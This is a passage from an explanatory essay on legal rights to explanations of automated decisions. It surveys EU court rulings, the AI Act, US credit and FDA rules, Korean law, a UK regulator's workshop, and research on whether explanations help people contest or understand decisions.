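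### A refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court documents as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

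Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK only limited explanations and claimed trade-secret protection, according to Antunes (2025). Austrian law supported this claim. A provision quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* generally denies access to information that would jeopardize a business or trade secret. An Austrian court nevertheless found, in a final decision, that the company had broken the GDPR by failing, at the very least, to give sufficient reasons for being unable to provide the information. The court responsible for enforcing this decision wasn't sure what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

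According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. Even a complete trace of a model's computation would therefore not satisfy the Court.

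A company can no longer refuse all disclosure by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore overrides a national rule that generally refuses access when a trade secret is at stake.

The lender with the three-factor formula could probably meet this standard in a few lines by telling the applicant that it used their income, debt and payment history, and adding the two counterfactual explanations given earlier. A lender with an opaque model could produce similar statements by running the model again with changed data. Describing the principles actually applied would be harder, and the press release gives no test for whether such a description is faithful.

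### Which decisions the European rules cover

Three EU laws give people a right to an explanation, each in different circumstances.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Consumer credit directive | A lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review |
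| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with such effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU largely closed a loophole that the word "solely" in the GDPR could have created. A credit agency might have argued that it only calculated a score and that the phone company made the decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

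The consumer credit directive avoids the problem, because it covers any assessment that involves automated processing, including one that a loan officer then approves. EU countries have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. The explanation must cover the automated processing's logic, risks and effect on the decision. The directive applies mainly to loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It probably wouldn't have helped CK, because a phone service paid for monthly doesn't normally count as credit.

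Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers decisions in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations", as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the text. The explanations cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a bank might comply without describing how its model works internally. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, according to DATUREX's copy of the article. It also excludes most medical AI, which the Act regulates through a separate list of products, so a patient whose doctor asked an AI system about warfarin would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

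In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date, so it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

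The right may be hard to use before December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A refused applicant could argue that the Act already lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Omnibus doesn't expressly settle this.

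Article 111(2), also amended, could limit the right for much longer. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts them from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. A private lender that kept using an unchanged model might then never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until courts or regulators clarify these points, the GDPR and the consumer credit directive give a refused borrower a safer basis for a request.

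### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a score below the cut-off. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, so the law in effect requires explanations to be faithful.

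The notice can still be very short. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore list "length of residence" without stating that the period was too short, so the applicant wouldn't learn what would have led to approval.

The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is a made-up example:

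| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Savings | 20 | 24 | 35 |

The applicant lost the most points on time in the job when compared with people who barely passed (8, against 4 for savings), but on savings when compared with all applicants (15, against 10 for time in the job). Both answers are acceptable under the commentary. The comparison group affects the answer for the same reason that the reference affects a Shapley calculation.

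Federal guidance on how this applies to AI has become less dependable. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, published a circular stating that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a policy of relying less on guidance. The Act and Regulation B require specific reasons regardless of the guidance, and neither makes an exception for opaque models. A lender that can't work out its principal reasons therefore can't lawfully rely on the model to refuse people.

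### A basis that a health professional can review

In the US, the quality of an explanation can determine whether the regulator checks medical software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion, however good its explanations are.

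The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that the software or its documentation describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the studies that tested the underlying method, and explain in plain language how that method works. The software should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unusual data. Advice for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the professional wouldn't have time to review its basis.

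The revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives only one recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An explanation can pass this test without describing how the model computed its output. A warning about warfarin could pass if it showed the patient's current drugs, described the interaction and linked to good evidence, because a doctor could use that information to judge the advice. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

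But the law requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many won't, even after training in how to use AI. The exclusion also lets developers avoid FDA review by providing a reviewable explanation. Researchers who put validation first would object to this priority, because software can then reach doctors without a regulator having checked how often it is wrong.

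### Explanation as far as feasible

Some newer rules limit the duty to explain to what is feasible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They also call for information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it, without attaching the same qualification.

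South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes a similar idea legally binding. Companies that provide high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to develop it. High-impact AI includes systems for healthcare, hiring and loan screening. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

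The weakness of such rules is that a company partly decides what is feasible when it chooses its model. If it picks an opaque model when a short formula would have worked as well, it can claim that a better explanation isn't possible. A regulator could prevent this by making the company show that it tested an interpretable model, or by following Rao's proposal and specifying the explanation's purpose, the cases it must cover and the error it may contain.

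According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the technical standard for medical AI, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, requires manufacturers who can't fully explain a system to justify the lack of a full explanation and take measures to reduce the risk. The standard also recommends showing the weight of each factor where possible.

The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, published that report in October 2025, after a workshop with regulators, clinicians, academics and companies. The workshop's test case was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One component extracts facts from the patient's records, partly with language models, and another matches them to treatments using medical guidelines and other sources. The participants discussed three ways to explain OncoFlow's suggestions.

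A written statement could describe how the system works in general. Participants found that current statements often lack detail about how users will interpret them, and suggested an official template. A flowchart could show the steps from a patient's record to a suggested treatment. Participants thought this would be a useful starting point for clinicians, provided it also showed which sources of information were missing. A factor summary from a tool such as SHAP could show which words in a report most affected the facts the system extracted. Some participants worried about relying on tools such as SHAP and LIME, because the tools themselves need explaining.

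The flowchart seems the most useful of these for a treatment decision. OncoFlow works in separate steps, so a clinician could compare the extracted facts with the patient's record and then check the guideline. If the system had recorded the wrong tumour stage, the clinician could see the mistake without understanding the language model. A flowchart that a language model drew to justify a finished answer would not offer the same assurance, since it might not match the steps that produced the answer.

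Participants also warned that too much information could reduce confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. They favoured a short summary with more detail available on request. The report presents these views as workshop findings, not formal MHRA policy. The workshop collected opinions and didn't measure whether any of the formats helped clinicians catch errors.

### Whether people are owed reasons

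Many of these rules assume that people should get reasons even if the reasons don't make decisions more accurate. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this view in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), arguing that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They need to know how a system of rules works so that they can plan around it, and what happened in their own case so that they can hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. A borrower who is refused a loan without reasons can do neither, even if the lender's model is very accurate.

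In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) adds an argument for requiring explainability that is aimed at people who care only about results. An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final choice. In one study Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those helped by an AI that was right 86% of the time were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less than the 55.5% for those without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters made worse choices with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

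Buijsman accepts that current explanation methods have done little to solve this problem, so these studies show only that accuracy isn't enough. The argument is stronger on correcting mistakes. An applicant may agree with every fact in their file and still object to the lender's reasoning. For example, a lender may count two recent job changes against someone when both were promotions. The applicant can't make that objection without knowing that the job changes mattered.

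In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue that the law shouldn't require post hoc explanations. People ask for the actual reasons behind an algorithm's decision, but they get a story that a second algorithm has fitted to the first one's outputs. Babic and Cohen call these second algorithms "insincere-by-design" and argue that their explanations often can't guide people's plans, reveal the real reasons or support moral judgements such as blame. They would prefer an interpretable model where one is suitable, and otherwise an open choice between interpretability and accuracy.

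Their objection applies fully to a language model's stated reasons, which often leave out what influenced the answer. It applies less to a statement such as "we would have approved you if your debt had not been high". The lender can verify this by running the actual model, and the applicant can plan around it as long as the model stays the same. But the statement doesn't justify the decision, because it doesn't show that the lender was right to give debt so much weight.

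Buijsman would require an explanation of the final decision, which a person can sometimes give even after using an opaque model. This works best when the AI's output is not close to the decision itself. For example, a lender could use AI to find inconsistencies in an application and have a loan officer investigate them, decide and explain why. If the AI instead recommends refusing the loan and the officer simply agrees, any reasons the officer writes may be as post hoc as the ones Babic and Cohen criticize.

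### What it takes to show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who is refused can accept the decision and change their situation, perhaps by paying off a debt, or contest the decision as a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods help applicants much more with changing their situation than with contesting the decision.

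They judge a decision by the lender's own standard. Suppose the lender wants to approve anyone for whom

p(x) > τ

where p(x) is the true probability that a person with data x will repay, and τ is the minimum the lender accepts. The lender doesn't know p(x), so it uses a model's estimate. The decision is mistaken if the estimate and the true probability fall on different sides of τ.

Suppose a factor summary from LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. The applicant may be right to find this absurd. LIME describes the model's behaviour across a range of similar cases, so the absurd result shows that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere in that range, but its estimate for this applicant could still be correct.

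Counterfactuals have a similar limit. The software may find a nearly identical applicant whom the model would approve. If the two should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict establishes only that there is an error somewhere in the neighbourhood of the case, even when the applicant is right about what is reasonable.

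They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning the decision itself.

Suppose the debt on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. At the three-factor lender, correcting this error would reverse the refusal, and the lender can't easily object, because objecting would mean questioning its own model. Correcting a missed payment recorded by mistake would not change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see their data and test a limited number of changes on the model. This departs less from counterfactual explanations than their paper's title suggests, since a counterfactual shows the applicant which entries are worth checking.

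**Conflicting models.** A lender could usually have trained many other models that fit its data equally well. Suppose it trains 100 of them in the same way, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the chance of error is at least

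min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is weaker evidence than a wrong record. The 30% is the minimum chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong, before anyone knows its answer. It doesn't apply to a particular refusal, because if refusal is correct, all 70 models that refused were right. The split does show that the lender's choice among equally good models could decide the outcome. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't prove that the applicant should get the loan.

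**Overlooked evidence.** A model uses only the inputs its developers chose. A student flagged by cheating-detection software might have dated drafts and handwritten notes that were not among those inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average, provided that the decision-maker uses the evidence as well as possible. In practice, a person would have to judge how much the drafts should count, because the software has no input for them.

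Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The regulation lets them express their point of view about a solely automated decision, which could include submitting new evidence. Under its introductory text, organisations should also correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The case for access to data is strongest, because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires companies to explain which data they used. The right to learn how other models would have decided is more speculative, since neither the Court's press release nor the wording of the GDPR mentions it. Training and checking those models would also cost money, and letting applicants run tests could reveal trade secrets.

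Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that factor summaries and counterfactuals alone shouldn't count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The Court seems more favourable to counterfactuals, because it suggested that companies describe how different data would have changed the result. But it suggested this as part of an explanation that also covers the data and how the company used them, so a counterfactual alone might not satisfy the Court either.

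### What developers write when a policy requires an explanation

A legal duty to explain helps people only if someone can write a useful explanation, and that job often falls to software developers. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well 194 graduate students did this. Most had experience as data scientists or software engineers, some from internships. They had about eight hours to write explanations for a device that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would use the device, and patients would receive the results.

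In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were one sentence long and others added detailed requirements. The versions also gave different purposes, such as preserving people's dignity, or no purpose. These differences had little effect. Participants mostly wrote what they found intuitive, and many claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't.

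In the second experiment, the other 70 participants received the detailed requirements, and their grades depended on complying. Compliance rose for most requirements, but only 20% of participants stated which personal data the system had used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy also required language that an eighth-grade pupil could read. Across both experiments, only four of the explanations for individual patients met it, and no participant met it in both the patient's explanation and the general guide to the device.

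Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the solutions would probably be incomprehensible to someone without machine learning expertise. In the first experiment, nearly all the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image, but participants often didn't tell the patient what the highlights meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Stricter enforcement did little to make the explanations easier to understand, although it led more participants to explain how the device fitted into a patient's care.

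The participants worked without the designers and clinicians a medical device company would normally provide, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves without showing them to patients or nurses. The results therefore show what may happen when an organisation asks its engineers to comply with a rule and gives them little support, but they leave open whether a properly staffed team could produce good explanations.

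A few participants did write explanations that seemed suitable for patients. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, described it in a sentence and advised them to see an eye specialist urgently. The researchers also consulted clinicians, who wanted less information than even the best explanations included. By the usual norms of clinical communication, the patient needed only the result, what to do next and who to contact with questions or doubts about its accuracy. The policy added the personal data that the system had used.
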